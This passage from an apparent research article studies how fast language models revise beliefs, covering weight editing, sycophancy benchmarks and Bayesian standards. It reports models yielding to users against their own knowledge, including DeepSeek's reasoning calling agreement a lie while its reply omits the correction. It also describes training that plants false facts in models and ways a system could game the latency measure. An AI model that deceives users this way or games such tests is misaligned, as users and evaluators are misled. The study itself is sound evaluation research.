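ROME treats one matrix in that module, W, as a lookup table that turns a key k (a list of numbers representing the subject) into a value Wk (what the model recalls about it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method

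1. computes the key k\* for "Space Needle" by averaging over 50 short random texts that end with the name;
2. searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a";
3. changes the matrix so that k\* now produces v\*:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a matrix calculated from the keys of ordinary Wikipedia text. For any other key k, the output changes by

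(v\* − Wk\*) × ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk ÷ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The second factor is 1 for the Space Needle's own key and close to zero for keys that have little in common with it, so the model should still place Big Ben in London after the edit. But the edit may not affect the answer to a question such as "Which famous towers are in Paris?", because the question doesn't mention the Space Needle and so may never produce the key that the edit changed.

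### What must change and what must not

Early tests checked whether an edited model gave the new answer to the edited question and to rewordings of it, and whether its answers about unrelated facts stayed the same. In one standard test, the editing method ROME raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the edited questions from 22.2% to 99.8%. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, added a score for whether the model also accepts what follows from the edit. For example, a model edited to accept that a viper is a vertebrate should also accept that a viper has a brain.

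Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, worked out the consequences in more detail for their benchmark, RippleEdits. The table below applies their criteria and the older ones to an invented company, Halden Foods, where Ben Cole, born in Leeds, has replaced Ana Ruiz, born in Lima, as head.

| Question | Right answer after the edit | What it tests |
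|---|---|---|
| Who heads Halden Foods? | Cole | The edit itself |
| Who is in charge at Halden Foods? | Cole | A rewording |
| Who heads HF Group, as investors call it? | Cole | Another name for the company |
| Which company does Ben Cole head? | Halden Foods | The same fact in reverse |
| Where was the head of Halden Foods born? | Leeds | A fact about the new head |
| Who heads the company that makes Brisk cereal? | Cole | Another route to the company |
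| Where are Halden Foods' headquarters? | No change | Other facts about the company |
| Where was Ana Ruiz born? | No change | Facts about the old head |
| Who heads Orme Mills, a rival? | No change | Facts about other companies |

RippleEdits has one more criterion, preservation, for relations that can have several objects. Adding a director to a board, for example, should leave the other directors on it.

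Some questions don't fit clearly into the table. The answer to "Who headed Halden Foods in 2020?" should still be "Ruiz" if Cole has only just taken over, but should change to "Cole" if he had been in charge all along and the model was wrong. The edit, *Halden Foods, head, Ben Cole*, is the same in both cases.

### What consequence tests found

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME and two other editing methods on models of up to 20 billion parameters. They counted only edits that worked on the edited question, and only test questions that the model answered correctly beforehand. Even so, average accuracy across their criteria was only 38% to 66%. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights, scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

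Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models and found that the model gave the old answer in only 20% to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text or declined to answer. A test that measured latency as the time until the old answer disappeared would count most of these failures as corrections.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models with questions that join two to four facts. For instance, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should give a new answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J answered 40.5% of such questions correctly before editing and 7.4% after editing with the ROME method. Yet in 84.6% of cases the edited model could recall every separate fact needed for the answer.

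The edited model's score should be compared with the unedited model's 40.5%, since the unedited model also failed to combine most of the facts it knew. When the edited model wrote out its reasoning, its score rose to 19.9%, probably because the new fact then appeared in the text and the model could use it for the next step. The results may not carry over exactly to ordinary news, because the main dataset contains some odd edits, such as one that makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E and moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing.

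Newer models still have trouble keeping an edit from changing other facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reran RippleEdits with 100 edits about well-known subjects. On facts about the same subject that the edit should not have changed, edited Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models were right only 41% to 65% of the time. These scores exclude edits that failed on the edited question, which left between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits, depending on the condition. In a latency measure, excluding failed edits is the same mistake as excluding censored cases, and it makes methods whose edits often fail look better than they are.

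For questions that depend on two facts, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) gives separate scores for the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question. An evaluator can then tell whether the model failed to apply the correction to the combined question or the edit damaged its knowledge of the other fact.

### Realistic questions and many edits

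Even the high scores on edited questions depended on generous marking. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to edit in the right answers to questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly. The edited models then got 38.5% of these questions right on average, whereas earlier work had reported about 96%.

Two practices in the older tests explain most of the difference. The tests fed the model the earlier words of the correct answer as it answered, so one mistake couldn't lead to another. They also cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct one. An edited model answered one question with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which the older tests would have shortened to the correct "April 1st". In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, letting the model finish its answer lowered ROME's success rate from 95.4% to 47.8%.

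A real developer would also need to make many edits to the same model. After 1,000 successive edits, ROME's success rate was about 0.1% on all three models that Yang and colleagues tested. A form of fine-tuning did best, at about 40%, and the other methods averaged around 3%. But fine-tuning damaged the models' other answers, and they scored only 0.4% to 20% on unrelated questions. A method called GRACE kept every unrelated answer intact, but only about 2% of its corrections worked.

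Later edits also weakened earlier corrections. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well initially, but its performance fell sharply as they added more. A latency measure that requires a lasting change should therefore include a retest after further edits.

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested updates on a larger scale with WikiBigEdit. This set of 506,035 questions was drawn from changes to the database Wikidata between February and July 2024. Five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters initially answered about 82% of the questions incorrectly. ROME and similar methods broke down within the first few hundred edits. Ordinary fine-tuning worked fairly well for about 100,000 questions before its performance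 declined. Averaging the weights from successive rounds of fine-tuning made the gains last longer.

Storing the new facts outside the model and looking them up worked best. Accuracy was almost perfect on the stored questions and 79% on rewordings, though running time up to doubled. The method hardly helped with questions that combined two new facts, because the search found both only 10% of the time. For example, to answer where the head of Halden Foods was born, a system must first find out that the head is Cole, whom the question doesn't mention. An assistant that can search several times should do better. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues had already built a system that splits a question into steps and checks each answer against a list of edits, and it beat the weight-editing methods by a large margin.

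### Corrections that hold under challenge

Training on many documents changes a model's beliefs more firmly than editing its weights directly. When Slocum and colleagues planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, they also tried AlphaEdit, a newer method that, like ROME, rewrites the value stored for a key. AlphaEdit often instilled one aspect of a fact but not a coherent belief, and the edited model did badly when asked about the fact's consequences or challenged on it. Making more edits per claim did not consistently help.

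Part of the difficulty was that AlphaEdit needs short statements with a clear subject and object. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough, but it doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the missing details makes the key, the vector used to look up the fact in the model, less distinct.

The models trained on synthetic documents usually applied the planted fact even to questions only distantly related to it. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, might use that fact when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Training on paraphrases of a single description, instead of varied documents, worked about as well for direct questions but much worse for questions about the fact's consequences. A Qwen3-32B model seldom revised the planted beliefs even when it was made to reason for up to 1,200 tokens and told to look for contradictions.

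Since these facts were false, the results also show how persistent an error in the training data can be. The training can also make a model bring up the planted fact in unrelated answers. One model that had learned false claims about the ALS drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix reduced these irrelevant mentions.

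### What a rational edit should change

A deeper objection is that researchers often can't say what an ideal edit would do. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 problems. For example, if a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and there is no agreed way to divide the probability among these possibilities. It is therefore unclear how the edited model should answer "What is Obama's nationality?"

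The right change also depends on the model's other beliefs and on the source of the new claim, which an edit usually doesn't include. Even the viper example from the 2021 test is doubtful. The test treated "a viper is venomous" as a fact that should stay the same when a model learns that vipers are vertebrates, but Hase and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that learning an animal is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, though it's hard to know by how much.

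To get an exact standard, they built an artificial world in which a person's job depends on where they studied. They trained a small model (83 million parameters) on sentences about this world and compared it with a Bayesian calculation:

probability of a job = sum over schools of (probability of the school × share of its students with that job)

Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that someone attended a new school, where 70% of former students are politicians, and 5% likely that they attended the old one, where 10% are. The probability that this person is a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 67%. The small model learned the edited fact every time, but when the edit should have changed the most likely job, it gave the new job only 1% of the time.

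That figure probably exaggerates the fault. The formula uses only the person's school and ignores the training sentences about their job. This is right in the artificial world, where the job in each sentence is drawn independently based on the person's school. In real life, someone who has read many times that a woman is a Hollywood producer shouldn't conclude that she is a politician after learning that she went to a different college. The experiment also used only one editing method, and Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better.

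Pinter and Elhadad argued in 2023 that developers shouldn't treat language models as editable stores of knowledge and should look to alternatives, such as updating the documents a model can search. Hase and colleagues reply that models still need to learn new facts over time, and that people need to be able to control a model's individual beliefs.

Slocum and colleagues avoid some of the ambiguity by writing a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the new fact is true, including its background and likely consequences. They then generate all the training documents from that description. For Halden Foods, it would state when Cole took over and what Ruiz did next. This makes the intended change clear, but the model then learns some consequences directly instead of working them out. A latency test should therefore leave out of the description a few consequences that must follow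 from the new fact, and use those as probes.

### Counting training examples

Most editing studies test a model once, after the edit. To measure latency, an evaluator could save a copy of the model at regular points during training and ask each copy every question in the Halden Foods table. If the copies answer the direct question correctly from 1,000 documents onwards and the birthplace question correctly from 8,000 onwards, the correction took 7,000 more documents to reach the birthplace question. With a method like ROME, the direct answer may change after one edit while the birthplace answer never changes, in which case the latency for the birthplace question is censored.

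Slocum and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how many documents a model needs before it adopts a new belief. They trained separate models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the planted belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. More documents helped with absurd claims and harder tests. Because they tested only four amounts, the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. The planted beliefs were also false. A true correction might need fewer documents because it fits the rest of the model's knowledge, although Hase and colleagues found in 2021 that fixing a model's errors was harder than swapping its answers for similar ones.

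An evaluator should report both the number of different documents and the amount of training. For plausible facts, repeating a small set of documents worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones when the total amount of training was the same. But for one absurd claim, cutting the set to 2,000 documents lowered the model's rate of agreement from 80% to 50%.

The reference updater's correct behavior is also hard to define here. The 2,000 documents all come from one invented description, so they aren't independent reports, and their number can't be compared directly with the one reliable article that might convince a person that a company has a new chief executive. How far each document moves the weights also depends on settings the developer chose. Comparing two models trained on the same documents with the same settings is more meaningful than subtracting a Bayesian latency from either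 model's latency.

### Counting days

For people who use a chatbot, the relevant delay is the number of days from an event until the chatbot answers correctly. Without search, this depends mostly on the release schedule. If events happen evenly over time and each new model learns everything before its training cutoff, then

average delay = half the time between cutoffs + the time from cutoff to release

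Thede and colleagues describe five months as a typical interval between versions of a large model, based on releases up to 2024. If training cutoffs are also five months apart and each model comes out, say, six months after its cutoff, a new fact takes 6 to 11 months to appear in a released model, with an average of 8.5. Facts that few documents mention may take even longer.

These are calculated delays. To measure real ones, an evaluator could ask a chatbot the same dated questions every day, in new conversations, once with search turned off and once with it available. Wikidata could supply the questions automatically, as it does for WikiBigEdit. The delay should be measured from the date of the event, because many Wikidata edits record much older events. The list also needs questions whose answers haven't changed, to catch a chatbot that names a new chief executive when the old one is still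 in the job.

With search available, the delay could fall to hours, provided the chatbot searches. The evaluator should ask as an ordinary user would, without telling it to look anything up, and should separately time how long it takes to correct answers that depend on the new fact. A chatbot might name Cole on the day of the announcement and still answer "Lima" when someone asks where the head of Halden Foods was born. The daily questions should continue after the first right answer, because the chatbot may give the old answer again if a search fails.

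## Telling correction from giving in to pressure

A chatbot that names Ana Ruiz as head of Halden Foods may switch to Ben Cole because a user quotes a press release that names him, or only because the user objects, which is sycophancy. A latency test that records only the chatbot's answers counts both changes as corrections.

Researchers who study sycophancy already measure how long a model takes to change its answer, but they usually start from a right answer and treat a late change as good. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) defines "regressive sycophancy" as dropping a right answer under pressure and "progressive sycophancy" as dropping a wrong answer for the right one. It focuses on regressive cases because a change from wrong to right isn't clearly an error.

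### How long models hold out

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models on SYCON Bench, a set of 500 conversations of five turns each. In the debates, a model has to defend an assigned position, such as that hydroelectricity is sustainable. After each reply the user writes "I do not agree with your argument" and asks for the model's thoughts again. The message contains no argument, so it is an empty challenge. GPT-4o judges whether each reply still takes the assigned side, and two measures summarize the results:

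Turn of Flip = average number of turns a model holds its position before the first reply that departs from it

Number of Flip = average number of times a reply's position differs from that of the reply before

| Model | Debates: Turn of Flip (maximum 5) | Debates: Number of Flip (maximum 4) | False assumptions: Turn of Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 | 2.98 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.90 | 0.02 | 2.35 |
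| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 | 2.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 2.63 | 1.93 |

Turn of Flip is a latency measure on which a longer delay is better. Qwen2.5-7B's average of 0.83 means that in at least 17% of debates the model failed to take its assigned side in its first reply, before the user had objected. The score therefore mixes failing to adopt a position with giving one up.

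The debate topics are also matters of opinion, so a model that drifts to a neutral answer has failed to follow an instruction without giving up a true belief. The last column of the table is closer to a false-correction test, because the user's question rests on a false assumption that the user defends for four more turns. But some of those messages offer anecdotes, and in a third set of conversations, about stereotypes, the user cites a news article or a study. A model that doesn't know the source is invented has some reason to take it into account.

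Hong and colleagues checked whether models missed false assumptions because they didn't know the assumptions were false. When asked directly, the models recognized the assumption as false in 51% to 75% of the cases they had missed. In the remaining cases, they may not have known it was false.

Changing the prompt can greatly change these scores. When Hong and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B reason as a third person called Andrew, its Turn of Flip in debates rose from 0.83 to 4.02. Because SYCON Bench contains no sound corrections, this result doesn't show whether the model judged objections better or just gave them less attention.

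*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has a mistaken user argue for up to 25 turns, rather than five. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user, reading each reply and writing a new one-sentence argument, usually with a fallacy from a list of 23. The tested model counts as having given way only if it asserts the false claim outright, so hedged agreement doesn't count. The table shows the percentage of the 100 questions in each category on which each model gave way.

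| Model | False assumptions: by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 62 |

After turn 5, Gemini was still resisting 49 false assumptions and DeepSeek 50, so a five-turn test would have rated them as equals. Over the next five turns, Gemini accepted 42 of its 49, while DeepSeek accepted 26 of its 50. The figures for false assumptions include two to eight questions per model on which the first reply already lacked the right answer, and a latency measure should leave these out. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, and a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

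In one conversation, the user insists that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek correctly explains that the sensors detect metal and holds that position for 11 turns, but gives it up on the twelfth. In its written reasoning on that turn, DeepSeek calls agreeing a lie and plans to add a correction, but its reply leaves the correction out.

When DeepSeek gave in on false assumptions, its reasoning still contained the right fact in 83% of the cases where the reasoning was available. For Claude, the figure was 50%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models chose to please the user and had not lost the knowledge. That fits the traffic-light case well, though a model can also state a fact in its reasoning and then talk itself out of it. An indirect question would help distinguish the two. If DeepSeek still lists a metal detector when asked for the parts of a traffic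 light, it changed only its answer to the user and not its belief.

The kind of pressure seemed to matter as well. The model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 20.0% of fallacious logical arguments and 21.6% of plain objections. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and it may have used emotional appeals when the model was already wavering. Adapting to the model's replies made the user more effective. DeepSeek gave way on 50% of false assumptions within five turns against this user, compared with 20% against SYCON Bench's fixed messages.

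### Pressure against evidence, and pressure from length

In SPINE, the user is wrong and the model can rely only on its own knowledge. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, the November 2026 study that supplied models with complete evidence, also tested four open models with a user who claimed to be certain of a wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The same model had given that answer earlier, without any evidence.

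The insisting user cut Nemotron-3-Nano's accuracy by 32.9 percentage points, from 73.2% to 40.3%. Accuracy fell by 12.6 points for gpt-oss-120b, 3.5 for Qwen3.5 and 2.4 for Gemma 4. Nemotron mostly adopted the user's answer. gpt-oss got 67 questions right without the user but not with the user. It declined to answer 34 of these and adopted the user's answer on 19. A latency test should count these outcomes separately, because a model that declines to answer has neither kept its belief nor adopted the user's.

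Each model replied only once, so these results show how often pressure outweighed evidence, but not how long that lasted. They also don't show that the pressure came from the insistence, because the comparison with an earlier wrong answer by the assistant changed the speaker, the wording and the request to confirm all at once. A model asked to confirm something false may reasonably reply that it can't.

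A model's beliefs can also change over a long session in which nobody is trying to correct anything. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after other activities. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political issues after reading long political texts.

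Geng and colleagues also asked models to choose actions that implied a position. Measuring only these actions, or only stated positions, would have missed part of the change. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more often than its stated positions (40.0% against 24.9%), and the reverse was true for GPT-5. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

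These shifts aren't necessarily errors. A debate or a book may contain good arguments, and no reference updater can determine how far either should move a view on gun control. But some of the movement may come from the amount of text alone, which matters for a latency test. A control conversation of the same length on an unrelated subject would show how much of it does.

### Accepting good corrections and refusing bad ones

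A model can do well on SYCON Bench or SPINE by never changing its mind. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) therefore also measures "correction selectivity", the ability to accept right suggestions while resisting wrong ones. The benchmark has 600 multiple-choice items and puts a model under pressure by expressing doubt, appealing to authority or suggesting a wrong answer. Sinha found that, among seven widely used assistants, willingness to update didn't by itself imply selectivity.

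When a user suggests an answer without giving reasons, a model can judge it only from information it already has, so a test of whether the model responds to evidence has to supply some. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* did so with four small open models. When a model answered correctly, a user proposed a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received a reference note with supporting evidence. In another version, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, starting with "I think".

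| Model | Right answers given up under pressure | Wrong answers corrected by the note | Wrong answers corrected by the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Llama 3.2 3B corrected the largest share of its wrong answers and Qwen3 8B the smallest, a gap of only about ten percentage points. But Qwen abandoned less than a quarter as many right answers as Llama, which most people would consider worth the fewer corrections.

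Training a model to resist pressure can make it respond less well to evidence. After such training, Llama 3.1 8B gave up right answers to fact-checking questions 32.9 percentage points less often, but it used the notes to correct wrong answers 53.7 points less often. On questions about obscure people and things, though, the same kind of training made the model better at both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. Training on both kinds of example together usually reduced the conflict between these goals but didn't remove it.

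The researchers found that yielding to a user and learning from a document rely on overlapping parts of the models, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also reports a partial overlap. If the two behaviors do rely on the same parts, a developer can't safely reduce one without measuring the other.

### Matched pairs

In the study with reference notes, the pressure and the evidence differ in more than evidence. One is a short challenge from a user and the other a longer note from nowhere in particular. A fairer test pairs each sound correction with an empty challenge of the same tone, length and source. Suppose a system wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether Ana Ruiz still heads Halden Foods. The evaluator makes two copies of the conversation. In one, the user replies:

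*I think you've got this wrong. The company's press release of 3 March names Ben Cole as its new head.*

In the other, the user replies:

*I think you've got this wrong. I've felt sure about it all week, and I'd like you to look again.*

After the system answers a question incorrectly, the evaluator makes two copies of the conversation, then sends evidence against the answer in the first and a challenge with no evidence in the second. Both messages have 20 words and the same opening. If the system doesn't change its answer, the evaluator sends another piece of evidence in the first copy and another empty challenge in the second. The evaluator probes the belief after every message, then uses the same empty challenges on questions that the system answered correctly to measure how often it abandons a correct answer (the false-correction rate).

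Small differences in wording can make a correction and an empty challenge hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. It cites another in which measured sycophancy depended on whether the user asked a question or made an assertion. If the correction is an assertion and the challenge is a question, that difference could account for part of the result. Evaluators also need to check that challenges meant to be empty contain no new evidence or reasoning. *Pander Score* (2026) includes a judge model for this purpose, instructed to decide whether a message adds evidence or reasoning that is novel, credible and meaningful.

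The table below shows invented results for three systems. Each system held 100 wrong beliefs and 100 right ones on yes-or-no questions and received up to four messages per conversation.

| Result | System C | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs corrected after one message with evidence | 80 | 45 | 10 |
| After two | 90 | 75 | 20 |
| After four | 95 | 90 | 35 |
| Median latency, in messages | 1 | 2 | More than 4 |
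| Wrong beliefs dropped after four empty challenges | 78 | 12 | 3 |
| Right beliefs dropped after four empty challenges | 70 | 6 | 2 |

C has the shortest latency, and a test of sycophancy alone would rank E first, but D is the only one of the three whose answers depend mostly on the evidence. D corrected 78 more beliefs with evidence than with empty challenges (90 − 12), compared with 32 for E and 17 for C. Whether D's two-message latency is worth six false corrections in 100 depends on how much harm delays and false corrections do.

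The row for wrong beliefs challenged without evidence is easy to leave out, but results for right beliefs can't replace it, because systems tend to hold their right answers more firmly. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told seven models that their answers were incorrect, and every model kept its right answers more often than its wrong ones. The rate of false corrections will therefore usually understate how many of a system's quick corrections it would have made without evidence.

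The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish the systems. With 100 right beliefs, D's rate of 6% is compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%, and E's rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. It would take several hundred beliefs per system to show that E really makes fewer false corrections than D.

The result for each turn is worth keeping as well as the totals. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues do this for ten models in medical conversations, scoring how far each model resists the user's view at each turn.

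### When a user's word is evidence

An objection without reasons can still be informative. Suppose users object to 40% of a chatbot's wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones. An objection is then four times as likely if the answer is wrong. A chatbot that was 80% sure of its answer (odds of 4 to 1) should drop to 50%. One that was 70% sure should drop to about 37% and change its answer, while one that was 99% sure should drop only to about 96%. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* treats factual sycophancy as moving further toward the user's belief than that belief justifies as evidence, so a chatbot that changes its answer after an objection isn't necessarily being sycophantic.

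A sensible system should therefore give way mainly on answers it was unsure of. Pal and colleagues tested this by scoring how consistently a model's tendency to keep an answer rose with its confidence, from −1 (it always fell) to +1 (it always rose). GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04, and on one set of factual questions it scored −0.89, so it was more likely to abandon the answers it had been surer of. The score depends only on whether this tendency rises with confidence, so a model that gives way far too often can still score well.

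An evaluator's challenge carries no evidence because the evaluator sends it whether the answer is right or wrong. But the system has no way to distinguish it from an ordinary objection by a user who may have noticed a mistake, so some of the false corrections in such a test may be responses that would be reasonable with ordinary users.

One solution is to state how reliable the speaker is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a study from Google DeepMind, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second message then reported the choice of another model, which didn't really exist, and gave its accuracy as somewhere between 50% and 100%. If a model has confidence p in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, Bayes' rule gives

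new confidence in the first answer = p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

A model that is 80% confident in one of two answers should drop to 63% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. If the adviser's accuracy is 50%, the disagreement carries no evidence, and confidence should stay at 80%. Because the model is told the adviser's accuracy, it has the information to recognize this.

By this formula, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma 3 12B switched much too readily when the researchers hid its first answer. When told that the adviser was right 50% of the time, it switched in half the cases where it had been 77% confident. It also switched half the time at 92% confidence when the adviser's accuracy was 60%, and at 96% confidence when the accuracy was 70%. Its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows after disagreement,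 but only 1.1 times as far after agreement.

When its first answer stayed visible, the same model changed it in 39% of cases after opposing advice, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Seeing its answer without any advice left the model about 21 percentage points too confident. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. In the 2026 version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues report that both biases extend to reasoning tasks.

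When the advice opposed Gemma's earlier answer and that answer was visible, the two biases partly canceled. Gemma's final confidence was about 9 points too high on average, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. An ordinary chat always shows the earlier answer, so a latency test in that format could give a nearly normal result for a model with two large biases. Running a second version with the answer hidden would reveal them.

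An evaluator could also tell the system that a user is right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time on such questions. With that figure, the evaluator can calculate how a reference updater would respond to the user's testimony and measure the system's excess latency against it. Real users don't come with an accuracy rating, so evaluators still need to run the same test without one to see how much the system trusts a stranger.

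Repeated objections from one user should add little evidence, just as several documents from one source do. Bayes' rule may justify a large change after the first objection, but it can't justify steady further change over the next 20 unless the user brings something new. SPINE's simulated user offers a new argument each time, but most of those arguments are deliberate fallacies. By the twelfth turn of the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek still had only one user's word to go on, and that user had been wrong from the start.

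## How the measure can be gamed, and what guards against it

If buyers or regulators compare AI systems by correction latency, developers have a reason to lower it, and some ways of doing so don't improve how a system handles evidence. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Strathern put in its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after central banks adopted monetary targets and found that the targeted measures no longer tracked inflation.

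*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Correction latency is vulnerable to the strong form. If a chatbot is slow to revise its beliefs, making it react faster helps at first, but past some point it starts abandoning correct answers too. This can happen without anyone cheating, because training strengthens whatever raises the score.

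### Always flipping, never flipping and staying at 50%

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. A system gets 50 right and 50 wrong, with a credence of 90% in every answer. The evaluator then challenges each answer once. If the answer is wrong, the challenge gives sound evidence that favors the other answer 81 to 1, which under Bayes' rule lowers the credence from 90% to 10%. If the answer is right, the challenge contains no evidence. The evaluator measures the system's credences before and after each challenge and adds up the Brier scores.

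One version of the system always switches to 90% confidence in the other answer, one never changes its confidence, and one revises its confidence according to the evidence. A fourth always assigns 50%.

| Policy | Latency on wrong answers | Right answers dropped (of 50) | Brier total before the challenge | Brier total after | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flip | 1 message | 50 | 41 | 41 | 82 |
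| Never flip | Censored | 0 | 41 | 41 | 82 |
| Always 50% | Nothing to correct | Nothing to drop | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Follow the evidence | 1 message | 0 | 41 | 1 | 42 |

A system that always flips its belief scores as well on latency as one that follows the evidence. Counting false corrections separates the two, but a system that always says 50% still has no errors counted against it, because it never holds a belief that it could correct or drop. Only the summed Brier score ranks the system that follows the evidence clearly first.

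The tie at 82 depends on the even split between sound and empty challenges. With 80 sound challenges and 20 empty ones, always flipping would score 17 after the challenge, and never flipping would score 65.

Some small models already come close to always flipping, without any training on latency. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, put 327 questions to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B and had 17 challengers, most of them other models, argue against each answer. When only the challenger was right, Qwen ended on the right answer 84.1% of the time and Gemma 93.2%. When only the model was right, Qwen kept its answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma 25.1%. Gemma would therefore have scored higher than Qwen on a test that included only wrong beliefs.

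Matched empty challenges guard against this, and one further number helps to interpret the results:

discrimination = odds of ending right when only the model was right ÷ odds of ending wrong when only the challenger was right

A system that keeps its wrong answers as often as its right ones scores 1, no matter how often it changes its answers. Qwen scored 6.0 and Gemma 4.6, so neither ignored the arguments completely.

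Abbasloo and Cheng then trained both models to answer a question, argue against their own answer, judge the argument and answer again. Training raised Qwen's discrimination to 9.1 and Gemma's to 10.6. But much of Qwen's change was a general shift towards keeping its answer when challenged. After training, it kept 88.9% of its right answers and accepted only 53.3% of sound challenges, so it would have looked worse on a latency test alone.

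The reported 12.3-percentage-point gain in Qwen's final accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Before training, wrong challenges to right answers were more than twice as common in this test as right challenges to wrong answers. If the two kinds are weighted equally, Qwen's average rises only from 68.7% to 71.1%, while Gemma's rises from 59.2% to 72.5%.

Training can also produce a system that never flips. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples in which a wrong answer is followed by a right one and others in which both answers are right. When asked to look again at its answers to 500 math problems, the resulting model changed none from right to wrong and none from wrong to right.

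A system could game the measure by keeping its credences near 50% so that it has nothing to correct, though so far this is only a possibility. Measuring excess latency would not prevent this, because a reference updater that starts from the same credence, say 51%, also crosses the threshold at the first weak item of evidence. A sign of this strategy would be stated credences near 50% on questions that the system nearly always gets right when it has to choose. Scoring the credences themselves removes the advantage.

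### Why the summed Brier score rewards honest credences

Let q be the credence a system has in a claim and p the credence it states. By its own lights, the claim is true with probability q, so

expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the probability the system reports, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. A system that is 70% sure therefore has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

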